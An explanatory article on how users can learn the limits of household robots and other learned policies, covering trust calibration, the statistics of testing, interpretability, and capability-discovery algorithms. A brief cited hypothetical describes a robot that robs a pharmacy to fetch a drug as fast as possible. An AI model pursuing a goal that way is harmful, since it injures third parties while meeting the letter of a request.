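# How Users Can Learn the Limits of Household Robots and Other Learned Decision-Making Systems

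## What a learned decision-making system is, and what it means to know its limits

A sequential decision-making system is a machine or program that chooses one action after another, each of which changes the situation in which it chooses the next. Self-driving cars, game-playing programs and household robots are examples. Many of these systems choose actions using a trained neural network, so no programmer wrote the rule for choosing and no manual lists it. People who use such a system still need to know what it will and will not do, and when it is likely to fail. Researchers in robotics, psychology and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have looked for ways to teach them this.

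In *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023) describe an elderly couple with a robot that learns and adapts to their household. They ask how the couple would work out what the robot can do, what effects their commands would have, and under what conditions. The robot's adapting makes this harder, since what the couple learn about it in March may no longer hold in June.

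### States, actions, policies and rewards

Suppose the couple ask the robot to put a glass in the dishwasher. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment: where the glass stands, whether the dishwasher door is open, what the gripper holds, how much charge the battery has. An *action* is a single thing the robot can do next, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left or closing its fingers. A *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. (A real robot has only camera images and sensor readings to go on. A glass behind the cereal box is part of the state but not of the picture.)

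A *reward* is a number that scores the result of an action. *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (Huang, 2019) sets out the standard formalism, the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor γ, above 0 and at most 1, that makes later rewards count less. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]. If a designer gives a reward of 1 when the glass stands in the rack and 0 otherwise, with γ at 0.99, a glass that reaches the rack at step 50 is worth about 0.61 and one that reaches it at step 100 about 0.37, so training favours speed. This reward does not penalise knocking over the cup beside the glass.

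*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Riedl, 2019) gives a starker hypothetical, in which an ill person sends a robot to pick up a prescription drug and return as quickly as possible. The robot goes behind the pharmacy counter, grabs the drug and returns. This robs the pharmacy, but it meets the goal as stated with the least time and money.

A policy can be learned by trial and error or by imitation. In trial and error (reinforcement learning), the robot or a simulated copy of it attempts the task repeatedly, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers inside it) so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. In imitation, people steer the arm through the task, and the algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's output in each recorded situation matches what the person did. Robot foundation models, large networks that turn camera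 images and requests into movements for many different tasks, rely heavily on imitation. Both methods produce a very long list of numbers, so the robot may grip a wet glass harder even though nobody wrote a rule telling it to.

Verma and colleagues imagine a café robot that follows a policy written by a person. The robot is at a table with a soda can, a plate and a bowl. If there is an item on the table and its arm is empty, it picks the item up; if it is holding an item away from the dishwasher, it goes to the dishwasher; if it is holding an item at the dishwasher, it puts the item in. A careful reader can see that after the first item the robot will be at the dishwasher with an empty arm, and that the policy has no rule for returning to the table. If the policy were a neural network, reading its weights would not reveal this gap. Such a system is a *black box*, meaning that anyone can observe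 its inputs and behaviour but nobody can follow the workings in between. Verma and colleagues judge that even specialists find it difficult to establish what these systems can and cannot do.

### Capabilities and limits

A list of the robot's possible movements would not help the couple much. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, explain why with a small game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the player must defeat a monster, take a key and leave by a door. The program's actions are keystrokes. An onlooker who knows the keystrokes still cannot tell whether the program can beat the monster, because that depends on how it combines them. A *capability*, as distinct from an action such as closing the gripper, is a result that the system can bring about through its own choice of actions, like clearing the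 table.

A robot's capabilities can therefore change while its actions stay the same. A software update may add or remove a capability without changing how the robot's arm looks.

A *limit* is a boundary in the space of tasks and conditions beyond which the system fails, refuses or does something other than what its owner asked. To know the limits, the couple need to know what the robot can achieve, what it will do when they ask, and how it fails. A robot that can rack a wine glass may still put it back in the cupboard dirty when asked to "tidy the kitchen". When two robots each succeed nine times in ten, one may fail by stopping and leaving the glass on the counter and the other by dropping it. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) lists the questions that lead users to seek an explanation, with separate entries for "What does it achieve?", "What will it do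 next?" and "How do I avoid the failure modes?", each with its own purpose.

A *capability description* is one format that can answer much of this. It states the conditions a capability needs and its possible outcomes, in words the user knows. The 2023 paper presents an algorithm that produces such descriptions by giving the robot tasks, and includes a description of the café robot's capability of picking up an item. The arm must be empty, the battery must have charge, and the robot and the item must be at the same place. If these conditions hold, the robot ends up holding the item with probability 0.7, runs out of charge with probability 0.2, and changes nothing with probability 0.1.

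These figures are only illustrative, but they show what a success rate alone leaves out. An owner who knows only the 70% success rate may calculate the chance of success within three tries as 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. But the owner can try again only if the failed attempt changed nothing, and not if it left the battery flat. The actual chance is therefore 0.7 + 0.07 + 0.007, or about 78%, and a fourth try hardly raises it.

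### The owner's picture of the robot

Owners predict what a system will do from a *mental model*, their own picture of how it behaves, rather than from a table of conditions and probabilities. Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens collected early research on the idea in their 1983 volume *Mental Models*. In its opening chapter, *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Norman writes that such a model must have predictive power, so people should be able to "run" it in their heads. He also found that they do this badly. Their models are incomplete and unstable, and they forget the details of devices they haven't been using and confuse similar devices.

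Norman watched experienced users of pocket calculators think aloud while they solved arithmetic problems. They pressed the CLEAR button several times before each problem, even on calculators that didn't need clearing. One woman wrote partial results on paper because she was afraid of wiping the memory by accident. Norman thought the repeated clearing made some sense, since people who follow one cautious rule for every calculator don't have to remember how the machines differ. A manual could explain what CLEAR does in a sentence or two, but there is no explanation that short for what a learned policy does.

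Some people use a system without any mental model of how it works. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a review of what software users know, describes people who print a file by copying out a string of commands that means almost nothing to them. This works, but they can't work out beforehand what a different action would do. A robot's owner can likewise have a phrase that works every evening and no idea what would happen with a crystal glass. Months of smooth use are therefore weak evidence that someone understands a system.

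People who lack a mental model of a machine tend to use the one they have for other people. Riedl argues that humans are practised at guessing what other people will do and why, but that this skill fails with learned systems, which solve problems in ways a person would not, even when they are working as intended.

Researchers check a user's mental model of a system in two ways. *Objective understanding* is how accurately a person predicts or describes what the system does. *Subjective understanding* is how well people say they understand it. Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, measured both among nursing staff whose unit had a robot patrolling the patients' rooms. The staff answered multiple-choice questions, such as what the robot will do after it raises a closed-door alarm, with each answer scored 0 or 1. They also rated their own understanding from 1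 to 7. Because the two scores are produced so differently, the researchers compare their trends and warn against comparing their levels directly.

Asking people whether they can predict a system seems to be a poor substitute for testing whether they can. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) introduces a six-item questionnaire on how predictable a system feels, with statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give". In the paper's experiment, 200 people predicted the output of a program that judges the sentiment of sentences. The correlation between feeling able to predict the program and predicting it correctly was 0.050, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Heatmap explanations made the program feel more predictable than bar charts did, but had no effect on accuracy. Adding randomness to the program lowered accuracy without changing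 how predictable it felt. However, in a statistical model that also accounted for trust and several other factors, people with higher questionnaire scores predicted moderately better. People with more trust in the program predicted worse.

Judging a sentence is a single decision, and a robot's mistakes may be harder to overlook than a text program's. But Schuff and colleagues suspect that their participants mistook their own opinion of each sentence for knowledge of the program. The same could easily happen with a robot in a kitchen, where people already have views on how to load a dishwasher.

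### Too much trust and too little

An owner with a wrong mental model may trust a machine too much or too little, and both cause problems. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* uses *calibration* to mean the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust beyond the machine's capabilities, and it leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of the machine's capabilities. It leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

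*Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) expresses two errors, overtrust and undertrust, as inequalities. P_auto is the probability that the system succeeds at a task, and P_trust is the user's estimate of that probability. The user overtrusts the system when P_trust > P_auto and undertrusts it when P_trust < P_auto.

The loss from an error depends on the job. Suppose the couple gain *b* each time the robot loads a glass safely and lose *c* each time it breaks one. Handing over the job is worthwhile if the chance of success is greater than c/(b + c). With good glasses, where the loss from a breakage is nine times the value of the help, that threshold is 90%. If the robot succeeds 80% of the time but the couple believe it succeeds 95% of the time, they will hand the glasses over and lose an average of *b* per glass. With plastic cups, the loss from a drop might only equal the value of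 the help, and the threshold falls to 50%. If the couple have seen one glass shatter and now believe the robot has a 40% chance of success at every job, they will load the cups themselves and miss out on worthwhile help.

A wrong estimate of the robot's success rate doesn't change the couple's decision if the estimate and the true rate are on the same side of the threshold. If they believe the robot succeeds 99% of the time when it really succeeds 92% of the time, they make the same decision about the good glasses as they would if they knew the true rate. So they can get by with a rough idea of the robot in general, provided that they judge it well near the thresholds of the jobs they care about. Lee and See call part of this *functional specificity*, the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes between a machine's different functions. Because people need to judge robots accurately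 near these thresholds, raising their trust is a poor goal in itself, and *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) argues for calibration instead of one-sided efforts to raise trust.

People can be surprisingly willing to follow a home robot's instructions. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had participants interact with a home companion robot that behaved either correctly or erratically and then made unusual requests, such as pouring orange juice into a plant pot and throwing away unopened letters. The press release *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* reports that almost 90% of the 40 participants followed its instructions. Trust in the researchers may explain some of this, since the participants knew they were in a university's robot house. People can also obey a robot without believing it is competent.

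### Owners and engineers

The engineers who built the robot don't fully understand its policy either, but they are far better placed to investigate it. They can run it on a test set, a fixed collection of situations with known right answers. They have the code and the training data, and often a simulator in which the robot can drop glasses without breaking real ones. The couple have one kitchen, and every trial uses a real glass. Even the algorithm in the 2023 paper normally gives the robot its tasks in a simulator, and Verma and colleagues acknowledge that users might not have direct access to one.

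That leaves watching the robot at work, which is slow. Huang notes that a passenger in an autonomous car might need hours or even days to get a feel for how it drives and which situations it can handle, because the passenger learns only from the situations that happen to come up on the road. Engineers can control a factory tightly enough to list what the robot will do in every possible situation, but they can't do this for a family kitchen.

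Engineers look inside a network to debug it, but non-experts, according to Riedl, are more likely to want a remedy. They need enough information to tell whether a sensor failed or the robot's model of the kitchen was wrong, and what to do about it now. They have to ask for that information, and Verma and colleagues point out in the 2021 paper that most non-experts hesitate to question a new AI tool and often do not know which questions would reveal its safe limits. For example, the couple may try the robot on every glass they own and never think to ask what it does when the dishwasher door is half shut.

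## Why testing alone cannot reveal all the limits of a learned policy

Suppose the couple do think of the half-shut door and decide to test the robot thoroughly. If their kitchen holds 20 objects and each can be in any of 10 places, there are 10²⁰ arrangements. Testing them all at one per second would take about three trillion years, even without varying the lighting, the angle of each object or how full the dishwasher is.

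Users could skip most of these tests if they knew that the robot behaves the same way in most arrangements. Moving the salt, for example, shouldn't affect how it picks up a glass. An engineer who had written a rule for this could check that the salt plays no part in it. Nobody can check a learned policy that way, and small differences sometimes matter a lot. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) describe a robot policy that puts a can of soup into a basket on command in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the soup ended up on the floor. They also cite benchmark tests in which slightly moving the objects cut the success rate of two widely studied policies, OpenVLA and π0, to zero, and that of a newer one, π0.5, to 38% at best. Such policies usually succeed more than 90% of the time when the objects aren't moved.

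### What a run of successes proves

Suppose the robot racks *n* glasses without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, and the attempts are independent and made under the same conditions, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper limit on the failure rate at the usual 95% confidence level. The limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. So racking 300 glasses without a failure rules out only failure rates above about 1%.

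The couple needed a success rate of at least 90% before letting the robot handle the good glasses. To establish that with 95% confidence, they would need 29 runs in a row without a failure. After 20 such runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the same confidence level.

Test results are good evidence about later use only if the tests resemble it. Successfully racking three hundred glasses in daylight is weak evidence that a robot can do it on dark evenings. Strictly speaking, the count also has to start again after a software update, because the updated robot may behave differently.

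### Long tasks and drift

Clearing the table after dinner might take 50 steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and any failure spoils the job, the robot finishes the job with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. So if the 300 runs without a failure were all single steps, they don't rule out a robot that fails to clear the table after two dinners in five. To succeed after 95% of dinners, the robot needs about 99.9% reliability per step, and confirming that would take about 3,000 single-step trials without a failure.

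Retrying failed steps makes the robot much more reliable. If it notices each failed step and can repeat it once with the same odds, a step fails for good only once in 10,000 times, and the whole job succeeds 99.5% of the time. Some failures, such as dropping a glass, can't be retried.

The 60% figure is based on the assumption that step 40 is no harder than step 1, however the first 39 went. This is often too optimistic for a policy trained by imitation. The demonstrations come from a skilled person, so the task is going well in nearly every recorded situation. Suppose the robot grips a wine glass slightly too high and the glass hangs at a tilt. If no demonstrator held a glass that way, the training data contains no example of what to do next. The robot's next movement is then more likely to be wrong, which can lead to a situation even further from the demonstrations.

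Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting error can grow with the square of the task's length. Let π* be the demonstrator's policy and π the robot's. Let ε be the probability that the robot's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the situations that the *demonstrator* meets. Let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. If J is the expected total cost of a task, then

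J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The square arises because the robot can make its first mistake at any of T steps, each with probability of about ε, and in the worst case it then incurs the full cost at every remaining step. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes this as an inability to get back on track. With ε at 0.1%, the extra cost is at most 2.5 for a 50-step task and 10 for a 100-step task, so doubling the length quadruples the bound.

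Many robots will do better than this bound, but *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that the extra cost does grow quadratically on some problems. The paper also offers a remedy called DAgger, in which the robot runs its own policy, an expert labels the situations it reaches with the right action, and the network trains on these as well. The extra cost then has a bound of uTε, where ε is now measured on the situations the robot itself reaches and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If *u* is 3, the bound for 50 steps falls from 2.5 to 0.15 with the same ε. But *u* is small only when the expert can recover from the robot's mistakes, which may be possible when a glass has tilted but not once it has broken.

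Later theory has both lowered and raised the bound. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the error can grow linearly with the task's length without any expert corrections. They assume that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the network can represent the demonstrator's policy, uses the same weights at every step, and is trained with an error measure called logarithmic loss. When the total reward at stake doesn't grow with the task's length, the error doesn't grow either. Their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game are consistent with this.

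A robot arm can move by any amount, so its policy can come close to the demonstrator's movement but can't match it exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that for some tasks of this kind, the error of a simple, smooth policy grows exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system damps small disturbances by itself. In a simulation they built to be hard, sending no commands ended with smaller errors than every learned policy. This growth doesn't happen in every task with continuous movements, since Foster and colleagues' walker showed none.

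Simchowitz and colleagues find that the problem eases if the robot commits to several movements at a time, draws its movements from a richer distribution, or learns from demonstrations that cover a wide range of situations. Some robot policies already use such techniques, but Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) write in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* that today's policies still fail under familiar conditions because small errors compound over long tasks. An owner who tests only short jobs that start from a tidy counter will rarely see such failures.

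### What any finite set of tests can certify

A tester who chooses each test based on earlier results might learn more about a robot than one who only repeats ordinary jobs. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) worked out what such a tester could establish about a black box. The results are fairly encouraging for average performance but bleak for the worst case.

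To certify average performance, the tester must know the conditions of use well enough to draw random test cases that represent them. The system must stay fixed during testing, and each result needs a bounded score, such as 0 for success and 1 for failure. The tester doesn't have to assume anything about how the system works inside. Estimating a failure rate to within a margin of error ε takes on the order of 1/ε² trials. For a margin of five percentage points, that is on the order of 400 trials.

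A company that sells to thousands of homes needs to know how its robot performs in many different kitchens. If *m* kitchens have nothing in common, the tester needs on the order of m/ε² trials, which is no better than testing each kitchen separately. If the kitchens overlap, the tester can use one set of trials for all of them by reweighting the results. For example, if wine glasses make up 5% of the test cases but 20% of what one household washes, each wine-glass result counts four times as much in that household's estimate. Wu and colleagues show that on the order of (1 + V) log(m/δ)/ε² trials are then enough, where δ is the permitted chance of a wrong answer and V, the χ²-radius, measures how far the kitchens differ from the best single mixture of test cases. Reweighting can't show how the robot will handle an object that never appeared in the tests.

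Certifying the worst case means showing that the robot never crushes a glass, or does so in at most a known number of situations. For this task, Wu and colleagues prove an impossibility result for Boolean circuits, which turn a string of *n* yes-or-no inputs into a single yes or no. If a yes marks a failure, the tester's job is to count the failures among all 2ⁿ inputs. One circuit might never fail, while another fails only on a block of consecutive inputs that could be anywhere. A tester who never tries an input inside the block gets identical answers from both circuits.

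Thirty yes-or-no facts about a kitchen, such as whether the door is open and whether the glass is wet, make about 1.07 billion possible situations. A robot's policy might handle all of them correctly, or it might fail in a block of 1,001 consecutive situations placed at random in a numbered list of them all. If the block exists, 268,000 tests have at most a 25% chance of hitting it. With probability at least 75%, the tester sees only successes and must guess whether the policy has no failures or 1,001. Using earlier results to choose the next test doesn't help, because every result before the first failure is the same. Knowing that the policy is computed by a simple circuit doesn't help either, because a circuit that fails in the block only has to compare its input with the block's start and end.

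The same circuit would rightly pass a test of average performance, since it fails in fewer than one situation in a million. But a household whose evening routine falls inside the block could see it fail every evening.

It is less certain how far this applies to robots. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks but haven't proved any. Their theorem also requires the tester to succeed against every circuit up to a given size, including those that fail only on isolated inputs, and trained policies may seldom fail that way. Testing can reveal much more about some other kinds of system. For example, a parity function reports whether an odd number of certain inputs are "yes". Any wrong parity function errs on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random tests would miss the error less than once in a thousand times. Algorithms that query a robot and describe its capabilities, like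 that of Verma and colleagues, also avoid some of these limits by assuming structure.

### What an owner's few trials are good for

A handful of trials can reveal a common failure but will probably miss a rare one. If the robot fails 30% of the time, there is an 83% chance of seeing at least one failure in five trials. If it fails 1% of the time, the chance is 5%.

A few trials can also reveal a failure that always occurs under some condition, provided that the owner thinks to test that condition. If the robot can never cope with a half-shut door, one trial with the door half shut is enough to make the owner suspect it, even if a hundred trials with the door open showed no problem. So an owner with time for ten trials probably learns more about the robot's limits from ten different awkward situations than from ten ordinary evenings. However, awkward situations are not a random sample of household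 life, so the owner cannot apply the rule of three to these trials to bound the everyday failure rate. Estimating an overall success rate requires different tests.

### Why one failure has several explanations

Suppose that in one trial the robot clears the plates but leaves a wine glass on the table. Its camera system may have missed the transparent glass. It may have located the glass but had no workable way to grip the stem. Or its training may have led it to treat "clear the table" as a request about plates. The couple see the same result in all three cases, but they should learn a different limit from each. If the robot missed the glass, a brighter lamp might help. If it can't grip stems, it would fail with every stemmed glass in any light. If it took the request to mean only plates, rewording the request might be enough. To tell these explanations apart, the couple would have to change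 the light, the object and the wording one at a time, and repeat each trial because the robot doesn't behave identically every time.

In a laboratory example from Ahmed and colleagues, a gripper closes just short of a bowl. An observer can't tell whether the policy estimated the bowl's position incorrectly or started to close the gripper too early.

Successes can also be ambiguous, because the policy may not have used the instruction. Grant and colleagues tested a version of OpenVLA on a set of simulated tasks, and it succeeded 100% of the time with the correct instruction. It succeeded 96% of the time with no instruction, since the scene was enough to determine the task. When they told another model, π0.5, *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts. A simpler explanation than disobedience is that the instruction had little effect on the movement.

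### What access to the network's insides adds

The impossibility theorem applies only to testers who see only inputs and outputs. Anyone who could read the failing circuit's wiring would soon find the two comparisons that define its block. Nobody can read OpenVLA's seven billion parameters in the same way, so researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* look for parts of a network's internal activity that they can name and connect to its behaviour. This work is recent in robotics. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) reported relatively little interpretability research in the field. (Vision-language-action models are a type of robot foundation model.) *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026) reported no known earlier systematic study of how such models process changed instructions internally.

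Examining the network's internal activity narrows down why some robots ignored their instructions. Grant and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the type of instruction from this activity, and it was more than 99% accurate. Information about the instruction had therefore reached the later layers of the network, but it often had little influence on what the robot did.

Researchers recorded a network's internal activity during one task and wrote it into the same network during another. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated attempts, π0.5 then followed the path of the recorded task, even though its camera showed a different scene. On a real arm, they moved the target object 10–15 cm after the recording, and the arm went to the old position in all 50 attempts. The recorded activity therefore carries a location in space. Without the injected activity, the arm went to the moved object,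 so the result doesn't show that the robot normally ignores where things are. The effect was much weaker in two of the other policies, at 52.1% and 57.0%.

Ahmed and colleagues come closest to providing the warning and explanation an owner would want. Their system, MIND, uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the robot's internal activity as a short list of active *features*. In OpenVLA, about 50 of the 16,384 features are active at once. A feature is given a name, such as "gripper closing next", only if that description is true at least 90% of the times the feature is active, including in attempts that were not used to choose the name. MIND then compares the features' activity with their activity in successful attempts and raises an alarm when the two diverge. In the case of the bowl, if "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, MIND attributes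 the failure to an early decision to close the gripper.

MIND's warnings work well in simulation. With π0.5, they caught 99% of failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. On a real arm placing a lid on a pot, the best version caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. That estimate is rough because there were so few attempts, and the main version's results were statistically compatible with chance.

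The explanations are much weaker. A language model turns the record of features into a short note, and the type of failure given in the note was correct in 15 of 48 cases with OpenVLA and in 3 of the 8 lid failures that could be scored. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the list of named concepts, which doesn't cover the phases of a task finely enough to separate one kind of failure from another. The names can also mislead about what a feature does. In π0.5, artificially strengthening a feature named for movement in one direction made the arm move in that direction less often.

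Researchers also disagree about how general these features are. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) distinguishes memorised features, which respond to particular episodes or objects, from general ones, which recur across many episodes. Ahmed and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues classed at most one in ten features as general, and argue that the figure is low because of how Swann's team built its autoencoder. This matters to an owner because an explanation based on memorised features may not apply in a new kitchen.

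So far these tools serve researchers. Ahmed and colleagues did not test whether MIND's notes help anyone predict what the robot will do. Grant and colleagues have put their features and more than 10,000 videos online in Action Atlas, a tool for exploring and reproducing their results. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a decision, have at least been tested with ordinary people. *RoboIRS* (2026) uses internal access for a different purpose, to steer a finished policy so that it copes better with unfamiliar changes to a task. An owner might benefit from that steering without learning anything about the robot's limits, and the steering might even change them.

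The alarm seems the part most likely to be used in home kitchens, because an owner doesn't need to understand features to respond to a robot that stops and asks for help. The manufacturer would have to build it, since building it requires access to the network and recordings of both successes and failures. In the lid task, the alarm typically sounded two seconds before the human operator stopped the arm. In a cup-stacking task, the best version sounded in all six attempts that failed at the second cup. It missed all four that failed at the first cup, because those attempts ended before the robot reached any state that the monitor had learned.

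## Algorithms that question a system and describe what it can do

An owner who could question the robot would need fewer trials with real glasses. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes a system that answers questions such as "When do you do X?" The system records what the robot did in many states and translates each state into yes-or-no facts with English names. To answer "When do you rinse a glass?", it gathers the states in which the robot rinsed one and looks for a short combination of facts that is true in those states and false in the others. If the robot rinsed dirty glasses both in the morning and in the evening but never rinsed a clean one, the system leaves out the time of day and answers "when the glass is dirty". Hayes and Shah demonstrated the method on hand-written controllers and on policies from reinforcement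 learning, including neural networks. They present it partly as a way for non-experts to diagnose faults.

The couple can learn from such an answer when the robot chooses to rinse a glass, but they would still have to find out whether rinsing breaks it.

Language models now let people phrase these questions freely. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, apply one to a planning method that simulates many sequences of actions and keeps statistics on each. The language model sorts the user's question into a category, checks whether the statistics are enough to answer it, triggers more search if they aren't, and writes an answer from figures such as estimated values and risks. This only works for a planner that keeps such statistics, so it wouldn't work for a network that turns camera images directly into movements, which has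 no search tree.

Both systems also rely on the user to ask questions, so they don't help with the half-shut door, which the couple never think to ask about. Verma, Srivastava and their co-workers at Arizona State University therefore use an algorithm to choose the questions.

### Agent interrogation

*Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) describes the first version, called agent interrogation. The algorithm starts with the names of the agent's actions and a list of *predicates*, which are properties that are true or false in a given state, such as "the arm is empty". It must find out which predicates have to hold before each action and which the action changes. A question consists of a starting state and a sequence of actions, and the answer is how far through the sequence the agent gets.

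The algorithm takes two candidate descriptions that differ in one detail and works out a question to which they imply different answers. It asks the agent that question, discards any candidate that doesn't match the agent's answer, and moves on to the next detail. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (2021) defines a strategy for questioning the agent as a function that takes all the answers so far and returns either the next question or "Stop".

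Choosing the starting state matters because records of ordinary use can fail to show whether a condition is necessary. If the robot's battery was charged every time someone recorded it picking up a cup, the recordings can't show whether it needs the charge. An algorithm that can ask the robot to pick up a cup with an empty battery can test this directly. Juba and Stern (2022), in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, work from recordings alone, but they want a model that a planner can use to reach goals about as often as the policies that produced the recordings. An unnecessary condition is acceptable for that purpose, but an owner who reads that the robot needs a charged battery to lift a cup will wait for it to charge for no reason.

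Verma, Marpally and Srivastava proved that their algorithm finds a question that separates two candidates whenever such a question exists, and that it never discards a candidate that matches the agent. However, the method describes individual actions rather than capabilities.

### Discovering capabilities

The paper on the Zelda-like game addresses this by finding the capabilities first. Verma and colleagues give the agent random tasks, each with a starting state and a goal state, and record every state it passes through. They then translate the states into the user's vocabulary. Turning the player to face left changes the picture but not its description in the user's words, so the states before and after the turn become one. Each remaining change between states is a candidate capability. If the monster is alive and next to the player in one state and gone in the next, the algorithm records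 what a person would call "defeat the monster". It replaces the names of particular objects and squares with placeholders and merges candidates that then look alike.

A few recordings don't establish all the conditions, so the algorithm then asks the agent questions. Because the agent doesn't know the user's words or the list of capabilities, the algorithm translates each question into two concrete game states and has the agent try to get from the first to the second any way it can. To check whether the monster must be alive for the player to defeat it, the algorithm sets up one state with a living monster beside the player and a second state without the monster. If the agent reaches the second state, the algorithm rules out the candidate that requires a dead monster.

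Verma and colleagues tested this algorithm on four simple video games, with agents that either followed a hand-written policy or searched for a new solution each time. Larger game boards required more questions. In nearly every case, agents that followed a policy required more questions than those that searched, because a policy often didn't pass through the states being asked about. The same problem would arise with a trained robot. If it never puts the glass on the left side of the rack, it may be unable to, or it may just be in the habit of using the right side.

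The paper proves that the agent can carry out each capability in the final description, and that with unlimited recordings the algorithm finds every capability the vocabulary can express. The game must be fully visible and free of chance. It must also satisfy *local connectivity*, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other state that has the same description in the user's words. The game meets this condition because the player can always turn round. A kitchen would fail it if the vocabulary included "glass on the counter" but had no word for "broken", because an intact glass and a broken one would have the same description and no robot could make the broken glass intact again.

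### A test with people

Verma and colleagues tested whether descriptions like these help users. They recruited 108 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and explained the rules of the Zelda-like game to them. One group then read descriptions of six capabilities, such as defeating the monster or picking up the key, while the other read descriptions of what each keystroke does. Everyone then answered five questions, each of which showed two pictures of the game and asked which of several sequences of actions would lead from the first to the second. The researchers discarded the responses of people who failed an attention check, which left 43 people in the capability group and 41 in the keystroke group.

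The capability group answered faster on all five questions, and each difference was statistically significant. They also got more answers right, although the paper reports no significance test for accuracy. Before the questions, members of this group had picked a short phrase to summarise each of the six capabilities. Everyone chose correctly for four of them, 91% for going to the door, and 84% for picking up the key. The other 16% thought the description of picking up the key meant breaking it.

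People can evidently read these descriptions and plan with them. The advantage over keystrokes is harder to interpret because the comparison was weak. In the sample question the paper reproduces, the keystroke group had to trace sequences of ten or more key presses across the board, while the other group chose between sequences of named capabilities, each of which stands for many key presses. Some of the time saved may simply come from not having to count squares. The comparison was also unrealistic, since nobody would teach an owner about a robot by listing its motor commands. A group that had watched the agent play for ten minutes, or had read only the rules, would have made a more demanding comparison.

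The questions also did not test whether participants knew the agent's limits. Participants had to find a route that the player *can* take, which someone could work out from the rules of the game without knowing anything about the agent. They did not have to predict what the agent would do on its own or when it would fail. The kind of failure that worries a household could hardly have come up, because every capability in the game works whenever its conditions are met.

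### Capabilities that sometimes fail

A real robot may pick up a glass one day and fumble it the next under seemingly identical conditions. QACE (Query-based Autonomous Capability Estimation), an algorithm from a 2023 paper by Verma and colleagues, accounts for such chance outcomes. It again requires someone to supply the names of the capabilities, which is reasonable for a product that accepts commands.

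The café robot, for example, can pick up an item, put one down and move between places. The vocabulary has five predicates: the robot is at a given place, its arm is empty, it has charge, an item is at a given place, and the robot is holding an item. Each predicate could appear in the conditions and in the effects of each capability, which makes 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 slots. Each slot has three options: the predicate must be true, must be false or is left out of the conditions, and it becomes true, becomes false or stays unchanged in the effects. That gives 3³⁰, or about 206 trillion, possible descriptions. The true count is somewhat higher, because "the robot is at a given place" could refer to either the start or the end of a move. Including probabilities would make the number infinite, so QACE estimates them last.

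QACE fills the slots one at a time. Take the slot for whether the arm must be empty before the robot can pick something up. There are three candidates, identical in every other respect:

- the arm must be empty;
- the arm must be full;
- it makes no difference.

To separate "must be empty" from "makes no difference", QACE needs a situation in which only one of them allows a pick-up. It can start the robot at a table, charged and already holding a plate, with a soda can in front of it, and tell it to pick up the can. If the robot can't, QACE rules out "makes no difference". QACE then gives the same command with the arm empty. If the robot succeeds, QACE also rules out "must be full", which leaves "must be empty" for that slot.

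QACE repeats every question because one failure could be bad luck. In the experiments, the robot made five attempts at each. If a full arm made no difference and pick-ups worked 70% of the time, the chance of five failures in a row would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.

Finding the right situation is the hard part, because reaching it may take several steps. QACE simulates the same commands under both candidates, each in its own copy of the café. It looks for a series of commands after which the copies differ, or after which the next command is possible in only one of them. This is an ordinary planning problem, so QACE uses existing planning software to solve it.

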